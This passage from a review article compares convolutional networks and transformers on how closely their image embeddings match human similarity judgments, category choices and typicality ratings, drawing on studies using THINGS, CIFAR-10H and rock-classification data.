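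The researchers also used multidimensional scaling of the ratings to place the photographs in a psychological space. Embedding distances explained 87 percent of the variance in that space's distances, compared with 8 percent for raw pixels. But these percentages are for averages over bins, which remove most of the scatter between individual pairs. On individual pairs, Peterson and colleagues' best network explained 19 to 58 percent of the variance. An embedding can therefore capture the average trend well and still predict many individual pairs poorly.

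All the models systematically placed pairs that people found very similar, such as two photographs of giraffes, further apart than the fitted curve predicted. The embeddings therefore probably exaggerate within-category differences that people ignore.

Convolutional networks and transformers both followed Shepard's law, so this result gives no reason to prefer either architecture. The exact shape of the curve varied between networks. CLIP and its open reproduction OpenCLIP, which are trained to match images with captions, consistently ranked among the models closest to the human curve. Both families include convolutional networks as well as transformers.

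### THINGS triplets

People in these studies compared fruits only with fruits and furniture only with furniture, except in the mixed set. The THINGS dataset covers far more, with photographs of 1,854 kinds of object chosen to represent the concrete things that English has nouns for. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected odd-one-out judgments of these objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the first large release, which contains 1.46 million judgments from 5,301 online workers. A later release contains 4.7 million.

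The objects form just over a billion possible triplets, so the 1.46 million answers sample about one triplet in 700. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart's group therefore collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets, and the disagreement among these answers gives the ceiling of 67.22 percent.

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared more than 70 pretrained networks, from AlexNet to ViT-G/14, a very large transformer trained on about three billion labelled images. With unmodified embeddings, a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet picked the same image as people in 37.03 percent of triplets, only a few points above chance, while ViT-G/14 reached 53.94 percent. Bigger networks and better classifiers did not generally score higher.

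#### How they isolated architecture

Two public networks usually differ in many ways, so the researchers looked for groups that differed in only one. To test architecture, they used 16 networks that an earlier project had trained with the same objective and similar settings, including ResNets, DenseNets, Inception networks and small MobileNets designed for phones. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 72 to 81 percent, but their agreement with people hardly varied. For example, Inception-V1 scored 50.43 percent on the triplets, and NASNet-L, which is much more accurate on ImageNet, scored 51.68 percent. With a fitted map, all 16 scored between 54.97 and 56.05 percent.

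To test the objective, they kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training images (ImageNet) fixed. The table shows some of the results.

| Training objective of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Triplets, unmodified (%) | Triplets, fitted map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the class, with cosine similarity | 77.86 | 52.82 | 56.73 |
| Naming the class, standard version | 76.94 | 50.89 | 55.97 |
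| MoCo-v2 (contrastive) | 66.40 | 47.85 | 55.94 |
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 69.68 | 47.28 | 56.37 |
| Barlow Twins (matching views only) | 71.80 | 42.44 | 50.50 |
| SwAV (matching views only) | 74.92 | 42.27 | 51.79 |
| RotNet (predicting an image's rotation) | 54.93 | 39.83 | 50.82 |
| Jigsaw (reordering shuffled pieces) | 48.57 | 39.56 | 50.11 |

The unmodified scores span 13 points, compared with about one point between Inception-V1 and NASNet-L. Among the self-supervised methods, which train without labels, the contrastive methods SimCLR and MoCo-v2 make two views of one image similar and push different images apart. Barlow Twins and SwAV only make the views similar. They produce better classifiers than the two contrastive methods, but their embeddings match human judgments less closely. Learning which images are different therefore seems to bring embeddings closer to human judgments.

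Even small changes to the classification objective affected triplet scores. Label smoothing, a common technique that stops a network from becoming too certain of its answers, lowered the ResNet-50's score from 50.89 to 45.78 percent but barely changed its ImageNet accuracy.

Training data also affected the scores. Four of the transformers had two versions, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and one on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000. For ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-S/32, training on the larger collection raised the unmodified scores by about six to seven points. With a fitted map, the two versions of ViT-L/16 scored about the same (51.42 and 51.27 percent). AlexNet, also with a fitted map, scored 51.30 percent after training on Ecoset, whose creators chose its categories with human vision in mind, and 53.84 percent after training on ImageNet.

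The researchers repeated the comparison on two smaller datasets, of 118 and 144 photographs. For each dataset, 20 people had arranged the images on a screen by similarity. The models' training objective and data again made a difference, but their architecture and size did not.

#### Transformers in the same data

According to the paper's abstract, architecture has "essentially no effect" on agreement with people. This is well supported for convolutional networks, but all 16 networks in the controlled comparison were convolutional, so it did not test whether replacing convolutional filters with attention affects agreement.

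The full results include transformers, and those trained on ImageNet alone did worse than convolutional networks, the opposite of the proposed transformer advantage. Without a map, two versions of ViT-B/16 scored 38.31 and 42.02 percent, while the standard ResNet-50 scored 50.89. With a fitted map, a ViT-B/16 scored 50.48 percent and a ResNet-50 trained with the same form of classification objective scored 55.34.

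The transformer and the ResNet had different training recipes, and a recipe alone can produce a gap as large as the one between them, so the gap cannot be attributed to attention. Two versions of ResNet-152, both trained to classify ImageNet, differed by more than that. With a fitted map, the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy scored 50.74 percent on the triplets, and the other scored 56.04 percent.

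The CLIP networks allow a fairer comparison, since they share a training objective and a dataset. With a fitted map, the five CLIP ResNets scored between 59.92 and 61.07 percent, and the three CLIP transformers fell within that range, between 60.54 and 60.72 percent. The two groups differ mainly in architecture, although the ResNets also use an attention layer to pool their features. The difference in architecture had no visible effect on how well the networks predicted human choices.

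All the caption-trained networks and ViT-G/14 scored between 60 and 61.5 percent with a fitted map, although the caption datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that even larger datasets would close the remaining gap to the ceiling.

#### Fewer categories, closer agreement

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks resembling AlexNet from scratch on ImageNet, but with the images sorted into only 2 to 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000. The classes were formed automatically from the embeddings of a pretrained AlexNet or CLIP model, or from raw pixels.

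On the THINGS judgments, the coarsely trained networks had the highest rank correlation with people of all the models compared, which included ordinary classifiers, DINO and CLIP. With a changed training objective, an old convolutional design thus matched human judgments better than much newer networks did. However, the class labels derived from CLIP carry some of what CLIP learned from captions, so the coarsely trained networks did not learn from ImageNet alone.

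#### Which concepts the networks missed

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of object. To examine these differences, Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, a statistical model fitted to the human answers. VICE describes each object by 45 dimensions, such as how animal-like or food-related it is, and predicts about 64 percent of the answers. The researchers kept the triplets that VICE predicted correctly and sorted them by the dimension that best explained why people had paired two of the objects.

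Networks represented food and animals well, but did poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty, where what the objects have in common is hard to see in a photograph. A ball and a racket look nothing alike, but people pair them because they know how they are used. The caption-trained networks and ViT-G/14 did much better than the rest on the sports dimension. ImageNet networks also made many errors on triplets that people judged very consistently, so human disagreement can't explain all of their mistakes.

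No network was best for every category. For vehicles, the best unmodified embeddings came from ResNets trained with the cosine version of the classification objective, and the caption-trained networks were among the worst. For animals, the caption-trained networks did well and those trained on ImageNet did worst. A study of vehicles could therefore rank the same networks in the opposite order from a study of animals.

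### What people and networks attend to

These results leave open whether a network that gives the same answer as a person does so on the same basis. To examine this, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, gave a network the same odd-one-out task as people. They used VGG-16 embeddings of 24,102 THINGS photographs to generate answers for 20 million triplets, then fitted VICE separately to these answers and to the 4.7 million human ones.

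The number of dimensions was similar, 68 for people and 70 for the network, and tables of similarities rebuilt from the two sets had a correlation of 0.55. But raters who did not know which dimensions came from people judged most of the human ones to be semantic, meaning that they concerned what an object is or what it is for. They judged far more of the network's dimensions to be visual, such as roundness or greenness, or a mix of visual and semantic.

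Even dimensions that seemed to match differed somewhat. Both people and VGG-16 had a dimension for animals, but animals scored consistently high only on the human one. On the network's dimension, some animals scored very low, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Photographs of animals often contain such things, so the network may have learned them as part of the category.

The researchers then removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the predicted answer to each triplet changed. Semantic dimensions most influenced people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions most influenced the network's. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same image but relied on different dimensions. Odd-one-out accuracy counts these cases as full agreement, so it overstates how similar their representations are.

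Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in one of them, a CLIP model. Training on captions therefore reduces the bias but does not remove it.

#### Dimensions that many networks share

In a 2026 study, Mahner and colleagues looked for dimensions that recur across networks and tested whether humans share them. They used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, twelve for each kind of object, and reduced the similarities between the photographs in each of 162 networks to 50 dimensions. For every pair of networks, they matched the dimensions one to one. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in all the other networks, corrected for chance. The score is near 1 if every network has the dimension and near 0 if only one does.

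Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. People who viewed the top images for each dimension could make no sense of 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Most of the universal dimensions concerned kinds of objects, such as food or animals, rather than colour or texture.

Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 162 networks. When the researchers split each network's dimensions in half, the more universal half predicted 42 percent of the choices and the other half 37 percent. Both scores are low, since guessing gives 33 percent, but the difference between them was reliable.

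Architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality, or how widely a network's dimensions are shared. The test compared 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers and 9 networks of other designs. All were trained to classify ImageNet, so the test compared attention with convolution while holding the objective and dataset constant, which the 2022 comparison of 16 networks did not do. However, universality is related to agreement with people but is not the same thing. Architecture also accounted for an estimated 7 percent of the variance, with a confidence interval that reached 29 percent, so a moderate effect remains possible.

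Avitan and Golan compared the distances between all 1,854 THINGS images across their vision models. With unmodified embeddings, the correlation between two models was typically only 0.2 to 0.5. The models became much more alike after Avitan and Golan fitted each one to human choices. This helps explain why networks whose scores differ by many points without a fitted map often score almost the same with one.

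### A ResNet-50 and DINOv2 on three datasets

In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (November 2026), Vera measured distances between categories, such as cats and trucks, in the unmodified embeddings of eight trained networks and an untrained ResNet-50, and in raw pixels. Vera correlated these with human distances from three sources: the THINGS triplets (3,400 pairs of categories), ImageNet-HSJ's similarity judgments of photographs (1,390 pairs), and CIFAR-10H (45 pairs), which records how often people confuse ten categories when labeling small images.

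| Network | Type | Trained on | THINGS | ImageNet-HSJ | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Transformer | Captions | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| CVCL | Convolutional | One child's head-camera recordings | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| SigLIP | Transformer | Captions | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | ImageNet labels | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2-base | Transformer | Images without labels | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
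| DINOv2-small | Transformer | Images without labels | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet labels | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| MAE | Transformer | Filling in hidden patches | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | Convolutional | Nothing | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Raw pixels | None | Nothing | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The ResNet-50, a design from 2015, had a higher correlation than DINOv2-base on THINGS (0.62 against 0.52) and on CIFAR-10H (0.91 against 0.68). DINOv2-base was slightly ahead on ImageNet-HSJ (0.55 against 0.53). These results are inconsistent with a general advantage for transformers.

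But comparing the ResNet-50 with DINOv2 can't show an advantage for convolution either. The ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet's labels, while DINOv2 learned without labels from about a hundred times as many images. The ResNet-50's embedding is an average over the image, and DINOv2's is a class token. Any of these differences could explain the gap in their results.

The supervised ViT-B/16 is more comparable to the ResNet-50 because both learned from ImageNet labels. Its correlation was much lower than the ResNet-50's on THINGS and CIFAR-10H and slightly higher on ImageNet-HSJ. The comparison is still inexact because Google first trained this ViT on ImageNet-21K, and the two networks' standard preprocessing crops images differently.

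The correlations of the table's five base-size transformers with the THINGS distances depend heavily on training, ranging from 0.29 for MAE to 0.70 for OpenCLIP. That range is wider than the gap between the ResNet-50 and either DINOv2-base or the supervised ViT. CVCL, a convolutional network trained on recordings from one child's camera, came within 0.02 of the best transformer on THINGS.

The CIFAR-10H column deserves less weight than the other two because it has only 45 pairs, and for DINOv2-small the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.61 to 0.90. Even the untrained network reached 0.53 on that dataset, so a high score is easier to reach there. CIFAR-10H also measures confusion between categories, which is related to similarity but not identical to it. In the THINGS and ImageNet-HSJ comparisons, people and networks were given different pictures. Vera computed the embeddings from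 CIFAR images, which are 32 pixels wide, and matched their categories by name to those that people had judged. The correlations therefore describe how networks arrange categories, not how they compare individual photographs.

### Similarity without a stated context

The studies so far asked people how similar things are without specifying a purpose. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1977 to treating similarity as a distance, because people's judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky, who developed the generalized context model, showed that distances can still predict judgments very well if each dimension is weighted to suit the context.

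An unmodified embedding has no such weights, so the cosine similarity of a robin and a penguin is the same whether the third image is a bat or a fish. The third image in an odd-one-out task supplies some context, but a score over a million triplets averages across all these contexts. A person deciding whether a penguin belongs to a particular category has only one context to consider.

In the main part of the study, Vera reanalysed experiments by Molly Lewis and Michael Frank in which 520 adults learned invented words. On each trial, people saw one or three example photographs for a word, such as three Dalmatians, and then chose from a set of 24 all the photographs that the word could also name. For each network, Vera measured the distance from each of the 24 photographs to the average of the examples.

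Within the domain of the word, such as animals, people were less likely to choose a photograph the further it lay from the examples. This held for all eight trained networks and for the untrained one, so learned features can't be the whole explanation. In a later check that let the effect of distance vary between photographs, the effect was still negative for seven of the eight trained networks, but statistically clear for only five.

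The networks also ranked differently on word choices than on similarity judgments. The supervised ViT-B/16 had one of the lowest correlations with the THINGS distances but the steepest relation to people's word choices. CVCL had one of the highest correlations with THINGS, but its relation to word choices was weaker than the untrained network's. Vera treats the order of these slopes as approximate, but differences this large suggest that a good score on similarity judgments does not guarantee a good account of how people extend a category.

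Distance did not explain the largest effect in the data. After seeing three Dalmatians, or three equally similar examples from another domain, people extended the word to 1.1 percent of the photographs that shared only the broad category, such as other animals. After seeing three different kinds of animal, vegetable or vehicle, they extended it to 77.5 percent. The average distance from the examples to these photographs barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.85 in DINOv2-small. People apparently inferred from the variety of the examples how broadly the word was meant to apply. Using distances to the individual examples instead of to their average did not explain the effect either.

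Vera also ran an exploratory test in which a network accepted a photograph if it was at least as close to the average of the other examples as the least typical example was. People chose a photograph of a turtle in 431 of 600 sessions after seeing three different animals, but in only one after seeing three different vehicles. DINOv2-base accepted the turtle in both cases, and the supervised ViT-B/16 rejected it in both.

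## Category choices and typicality ratings

Researchers can compare similarity judgments directly with distances between embeddings, but to predict category judgments they also need a theory of how people categorize. For example, people might decide whether a blurry photograph shows a deer or a horse by comparing the animal with an average deer and an average horse, or with many deer and horses they remember. If a prediction is wrong, the embedding may lack something that people see, or the theory may be wrong about how people categorize. Several studies have tried to distinguish these two problems by combining different embeddings with different theories.

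### Sorting photographs into ten categories

In their 2020 study, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,570 people to label the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard computer-vision collection, using ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so the researchers enlarged them to 160. Each person labelled 200 images as quickly and accurately as possible. This produced 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, published as CIFAR-10H.

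On average, people gave the official label 95 percent of the time, and everyone agreed on about a third of the images. About 200 images divided people strongly, and about 1,000 more divided them moderately. People most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and automobiles with trucks. A model of these data has to predict both the most common label and how the answers divide among the labels.

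The researchers described every image in five ways. Two of these, the raw pixels and a hand-designed summary of edge directions, involved no learning. The other three were embeddings from convolutional networks. AlexNet and the newer DenseNet were trained to classify 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images. BiGAN, an image generator that Peterson and colleagues had also tested, was trained without labels.

They then fed each description into prototype and exemplar models. The simplest prototype model compares a photograph with the average of each category's 1,000 members and weights all features equally. A "linear" version fits one weight per feature to people's choices. A "quadratic" version fits a separate set of weights for each category, so a feature can count more for frogs than for ships. The exemplar model compares the photograph with all 1,000 members of each category, with or without fitted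 weights. The researchers tested each model on images they had not used to fit it, and a model scored well if it gave a high probability to the labels people had chosen.

The choice of embedding affected the scores much more than the category model did. The category models captured people's choices well with AlexNet or DenseNet, but all of them did poorly with pixels, edge features or BiGAN, so the problem probably lay in those three embeddings. Convolution does not explain the difference, because BiGAN is convolutional too. Battleday and colleagues attribute it to training on labels. But AlexNet and DenseNet had learned the same ten categories that people were choosing between, an advantage that a network trained on a different dataset would not have.

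A classifier gives a probability for each label, so the researchers checked whether a category model adds anything to the network's own output. DenseNet's output did about as well as the category models on images that nearly everyone labelled alike, but the quadratic prototype model and the exemplar model did better on ambiguous images. The best prototype model also predicted people's second most common label 3 percent better than the best network output and 2 percent better than the exemplar model. The successful models all had weights or scales fitted to human choices, so the gain came partly from adjusting the embedding and not only from the theory.

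#### Why simple prototypes were enough

Exemplar models had usually done better in laboratory experiments, but the linear and quadratic prototype models did about as well on these photographs. Battleday and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of dimensions. A prototype model that uses the same weights for every category can only separate categories with flat boundaries, which limits it severely when there are few dimensions.

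Suppose items have two features, each either 1 or −1. Category A contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and category B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each category averages to (0, 0), so a prototype model can't distinguish them. An exemplar model can, because every item is closest to its own stored copy. If we add a third feature, the product of the first two, the average of A becomes (0, 0, 1) and the average of B becomes (0, 0, −1), so the prototype model classifies all four items correctly. Each added feature is another dimension on which the averages can differ.

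The researchers tested this idea with artificial categories. The more complex categories each consisted of two separate clusters of points, a structure that had favoured exemplar models in the laboratory. The researchers varied the number of dimensions and the number of training examples, averaging over 300 random sets of categories for each combination. With few dimensions, the exemplar model's lead grew as the training examples increased. With many dimensions and many examples, the two models were equally accurate.

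The way the networks were trained may explain why prototype models did well on the photographs. AlexNet and DenseNet end in a layer that separates categories with flat boundaries, so training arranges their embeddings in a way that suits prototype models. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that prototype models also matched exemplar models on pixels and edge features, which were not trained for flat boundaries. The reply is only partly convincing, because both kinds of model predicted people's choices poorly from those features. The result therefore shows that prototypes are sufficient for predicting choices from these embeddings, but it doesn't establish that people store averages.

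The study included no transformers. In Vera's later comparison, a ResNet-50 matched the pattern of confusions in CIFAR-10H better than a supervised ViT-B/16 did, though the comparison covered only 45 pairs of categories. Researchers still use CIFAR-10H to test whether a network is uncertain about the same images as people are, as in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). The second paper trains its models on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and uses the human answers only for testing, so any match can't come from training on those answers.

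### Predicting typicality

Photographs that everyone labels "bird" can still differ in how typical they are of birds. If prototype theory is right and the embedding is good, typical members should lie close to the category's average.

Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) tested this in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* for 27 categories, such as birds, trees and kitchen utensils. They collected at least 20 photographs of each category member from the web, replaced most of the backgrounds with plain white, and averaged the photographs' embeddings to get one embedding per member. They then averaged the members' embeddings to get the category's prototype, and correlated the members' cosine similarities to the prototype with human typicality ratings.

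In a pilot test with birds and the convolutional network VGG-19, averaging many photographs of each bird gave a correlation of 0.242. Using one randomly chosen photograph of each bird instead, repeated 100 times, gave correlations from −0.247 to 0.469. The results of a typicality study that uses one picture per item may therefore depend mostly on which pictures were chosen.

The table shows average rank correlations over the 27 categories for some of the models.

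| Model | Type | Correlation with human typicality |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | Transformer | 0.146 |
| AlexNet | Convolutional | 0.140 |
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 0.109 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 0.077 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.069 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | 0.058 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 0.058 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.037 |
| Inception-V3 | Convolutional | 0.015 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, photographs | Transformer | 0.265 |
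| CLIP ViT-L/14, words | Text network | 0.412 |
| MiniLM | Language model | 0.429 |

Among the image classifiers, the best transformer and the oldest convolutional network scored almost the same. The average correlation was 0.09 for the four transformers and 0.07 for the ten convolutional networks. Correlations varied so much between categories that each model's average has a standard error of about 0.04, so neither this difference nor the one between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 is reliable. Training had a larger effect. CLIP's ViT-L/14 reached 0.265 from photographs alone, while the similarly sized ViT-L/16 trained as a classifier reached 0.077.

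Language models, which used only the items' names, did much better than the vision models. The best pair, AlexNet and MiniLM, reached about 0.50, compared with 0.43 for MiniLM alone. But some of that gain may not carry over to new items. The researchers fitted the combination separately to each category and scored it on the same items, and adding a predictor can't make such a fit worse.

The way typicality was measured may explain much of the vision models' low correlations with the human data. Vemuri and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which 250 people listed as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds. They defined an item's typicality as the share of people who named it, rather than using ratings of how good an example it is. That share depends on how easily a word comes to mind. A penguin is an unusual bird but a very familiar one, so many people might name it.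 A photograph need not show how easily a word comes to mind, whereas a language model learns from how people use the words. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence against the embeddings or against prototype theory.

#### Response times

Response speed is another measure of typicality, since people usually recognise typical members of a category faster. In *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* (Durovic, Mur and colleagues, 2026), people saw a photograph of biking, cooking, dressing, eating or golf for 300 milliseconds and judged whether a word matched it. The researchers embedded the photographs with a CLIP ResNet-50 and measured each one's distance to the average photograph of an action and to the embedding of the action's name.

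Both distances predicted response times. People confirmed a matching word faster when the photograph lay near its category's average or name, and took longer to reject a wrong word when the photograph lay near that word's category. Distance to the name was the better predictor for matching words, and distance to the average photograph was better for wrong ones. The full CLIP model, trained on 400 million images, predicted response times better than a smaller CLIP model and a network that learned only from images, both trained on the same 15 million images. The results show that a largely convolutional network can capture differences in typicality with suitable training, but the study did not compare architectures.

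#### Forty-two networks compared

In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) developed three methods for finding which members of everyday categories a network represents as most and least typical. They applied these methods to 42 networks trained on ImageNet, including older convolutional networks, ConvNeXts, vision transformers and convolutional-transformer hybrids. The members identified as typical overlapped to a significant degree across networks and largely matched human typicality judgments.

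The more the networks agree with one another, the less they can differ in how closely they match people. But the paper combines its results across networks, so they do not show whether transformers or convolutional networks matched people better. The study's code repository (2024) contains separate results for each network, along with a suggestion to use them to examine how architecture affects typicality.

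The same researchers did compare individual networks in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories* (2025), but they used WordNet as the reference instead of human judgments. WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so that a poodle falls under dogs and a dog under animals. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each class, which serves as a kind of template. Filus and Domańska computed the cosine similarity between the templates for each pair of ImageNet classes and compared it with how close the two classes are in WordNet.

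Two old convolutional networks, VGG-19 (0.375) and VGG-16 (0.371), had the highest rank correlations. ConvNeXt-T reached 0.322, the Swin transformers 0.24 to 0.30, ResNet-50 0.265, and the DeiT transformers, which are close to the original ViT design, 0.17 to 0.20. The 24 convolutional networks averaged 0.24 and the 18 transformers and hybrids 0.20, a smaller difference than the one between ResNet-50 and its revised version, ResNet50V2 (0.197). Several of the transformers and hybrids were also small networks, and small networks tended to score lower.

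WordNet is a questionable substitute for human judgments, so a network can score lower on this test because its choices are more like people's. By the researchers' measure, the closest classes to "ski" are lighter, pick, remote control, oil filter and pier. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, chose snowmobile, alp, ski mask, bobsled and snowplow, which most people would probably find more sensible.

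#### Crossing five embeddings with three theories

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, varied the embedding and the category theory independently. Their human data came from an earlier experiment in which 30 to 33 people looked at five photographs from a category and picked the most and least typical. They kept 785 categories in which all five photographs clearly showed a member of the category.

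The embeddings came from five vision transformers trained in different ways: ImageNet classification, CLIP, DINOv2, SimCLR (contrastive learning on images alone) and SLIP, which combines CLIP and SimCLR. The researchers reduced each embedding to 500 dimensions and combined it with a prototype model, an exemplar model and a linear decision-bound model. The decision-bound model learns boundaries between categories and scores an item higher the further it lies from the boundary on the category's side, so extreme members score higher than average ones. For birds, it would give the highest score to the photograph least like any non-bird, even if the bird shown were unusual.

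To predict people's answers, the researchers turned each photograph's membership score s into the probability of each combination of a most typical photograph i and a least typical photograph j:

P(i, j) = exp(s(i) − s(j)) / Σ exp(s(a) − s(b)), summed over all 20 ordered pairs of different photographs a and b

Random guessing gets both choices right 5 percent of the time. The best of the 15 models, a prototype model using the ImageNet classifier's embeddings, got both right 15.3 percent of the time. The noise ceiling was 32.75 percent, so this model covered a little over a third of the distance from chance to the ceiling. It did not consistently outperform the other models. The decision-bound models were the most accurate at classifying photographs, but they did not predict typicality any better.

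The models had similar scores but made different predictions. Inbar and Golan tested this by using each model in turn to generate artificial answers and scoring all 15 models on them. Only the model that had generated the answers reached the ceiling. With human data, the models' errors are similar in overall size but fall on different photographs.

The experiment does not show whether the embeddings, the category theories or both are at fault. If only the theory were wrong, replacing it should have clearly improved predictions for at least some embeddings, unless all three theories are wrong. Similarly, one of the five embeddings might have stood out if only the embeddings were wrong, unless all five lack the same information. Reweighting the embeddings' features produced gains that did not carry over to new data, perhaps because each category had only one set of five photographs.

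The classifier's slight lead is also hard to interpret, because the classifier was first trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the researchers took the category members for all the models. Its training had therefore covered these categories by name. All five networks were transformers, so the study can't show how convolutional networks would have done.

### Classifying rocks

Another way to locate the failure is to keep the model of categorization fixed and change only the similarity space. Sanders and colleagues did this with the generalized context model, an exemplar model, using data from an experiment in which people learned to sort 120 photographs of igneous rocks into ten categories. For each source of similarities, they used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, then used the distances between rocks to predict how often people put each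 rock in each category.

The sources included people's similarity ratings, distances between embeddings, and ratings by vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The researchers showed these models two rocks at a time and asked them to rate the similarity from 1 to 9. The "core" version of the exemplar model uses the eight dimensions and has three fitted parameters. The extended version adds five dimensions on which people had rated the rocks. It also fits a weight to each of the 13 dimensions, which brings the total to 16 parameters.

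| Source of the space | Variance explained, core model (%) | Variance explained, extended model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout's ratings | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| People's ratings | 83.5 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ratings | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B's ratings | 74.4 | 89.4 |
| CLIP embeddings | 72.9 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50 embeddings | 55.0 | 84.0 |

Exemplar theory explained 55 percent of the variance with the space built from the ResNet-50's embeddings and 89 percent with another space. The ResNet-50's poorer fit was therefore due mainly to its space rather than to the theory.

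To see what that space lacked, Sanders and colleagues rotated and rescaled each space to match dimensions derived from people's judgments. The ResNet-50 space correlated with those dimensions at 0.69 for lightness and 0.76 for grain size, but at only 0.01 for red or green hue. CLIP's correlations were higher for lightness (0.86) and grain size (0.84), but still only 0.09 for hue.

The embeddings may still contain the missing hue information, though. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions instead of eight, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Reducing an embedding of 2,048 numbers to eight dimensions could likewise have discarded hue information that a person would use. The core scores therefore reflect both the embedding and this reduction.

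In the extended model, CLIP's lead over the ResNet-50 shrank from 18 points to 5. The added dimensions and weights evidently make up for much of what the ResNet-50 space lacks. But those dimensions came from people, so the 84 percent doesn't measure what the network's embedding could predict by itself.

#### Why two models' ratings did better than people's

GPT-4o's similarity ratings predicted human classification better than human similarity ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings contain less noise than the human ones, which were few per pair and came from people who may have been tired or used the scale differently. With more ratings per pair, the human similarity space might well have predicted classification better than GPT-4o's. In the extended model, it predicted almost as well as GPT-4o's and slightly better than Llama-4-Scout's.

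A vision-language model might also rate two rocks as similar because it recognises them as the same type. Such ratings would help predict the choices of people who had just learned the types, even if the rocks looked different to people who hadn't. The study did not test this.

Sanders and colleagues also suggest that processing both rocks together helps. Fixed embeddings describe each photograph separately before any comparison, while a vision-language model can relate the two photographs before it answers. This possible advantage of attention depends on attention between two images, so a ViT that embeds one photograph at a time doesn't have it.

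#### CLIP and the ResNet-50

The CLIP model in the table, EVA02-E/14-plus, has an 18-point lead over the ResNet-50 that may not be due to its transformer architecture, because it is also much larger and learned from captions rather than class labels. The study's wider comparison of CLIP models and ordinary classifiers suggests that training mattered. Both groups included ResNets and transformers, and the CLIP models' similarities between types of rock generally correlated more strongly with people's than the classifiers' did.

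### Learning a category from photographs seen once

People already knew the categories in CIFAR-10H. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied how people learn new categories from feedback. Each of 91 people completed 120 trials. On each trial, they saw a photograph from THINGS, decided which of two dinosaurs, Julty or Folty, would like it as a gift, and then learned whether they were right. No photograph appeared twice, so remembering earlier answers was not enough.

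The correct answers depended on one of the dimensions that Hebart's group had derived from human odd-one-out judgments. Depending on the person, the dimension was how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In a second task, 82 people chose between two photographs on each of 60 trials and earned a reward that depended on the same kind of dimension. In both tasks, people soon chose better than chance and kept improving.

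The researchers tested 86 pretrained models, including some language models that received the object's name in place of the photograph. For the category task, they trained a simple linear classifier on a network's embeddings of the photographs a person had seen so far and used it to predict the next one. They retrained it after every trial, so it learned from the same examples in the same order as the person. A second regression then related its predictions to the person's choices, mistakes included. The score was

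R² = 1 − L(model) / L(random)

where L is the negative log-likelihood of people's choices. Random guessing scores 0, and a model that gave a probability of 0.7 to every choice people made would score 0.49.

All but one of the 86 models predicted people's responses better than chance. CLIP models took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task. Sixteen models predicted category choices better than the human-derived features that defined the correct answers, and 14 of them were CLIP models. The other two were a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels and a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match human judgments. One possible reason is that the human-derived features have one set of values for each kind of object, while an embedding also reflects how the object looks in a particular photograph.

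#### Which properties went with better predictions

Demircan and colleagues pooled the two tasks and correlated several properties of the vision models with how well they predicted people.

| Property of the model | Rank correlation with the prediction of human choices |
|---|---|
| Similarity of its embeddings to the features that defined the task | 0.67 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 |
| Number of parameters | 0.48 |
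| Separation between kinds of object in its embeddings | 0.29 |
| Intrinsic dimensionality of its embeddings | −0.32 |

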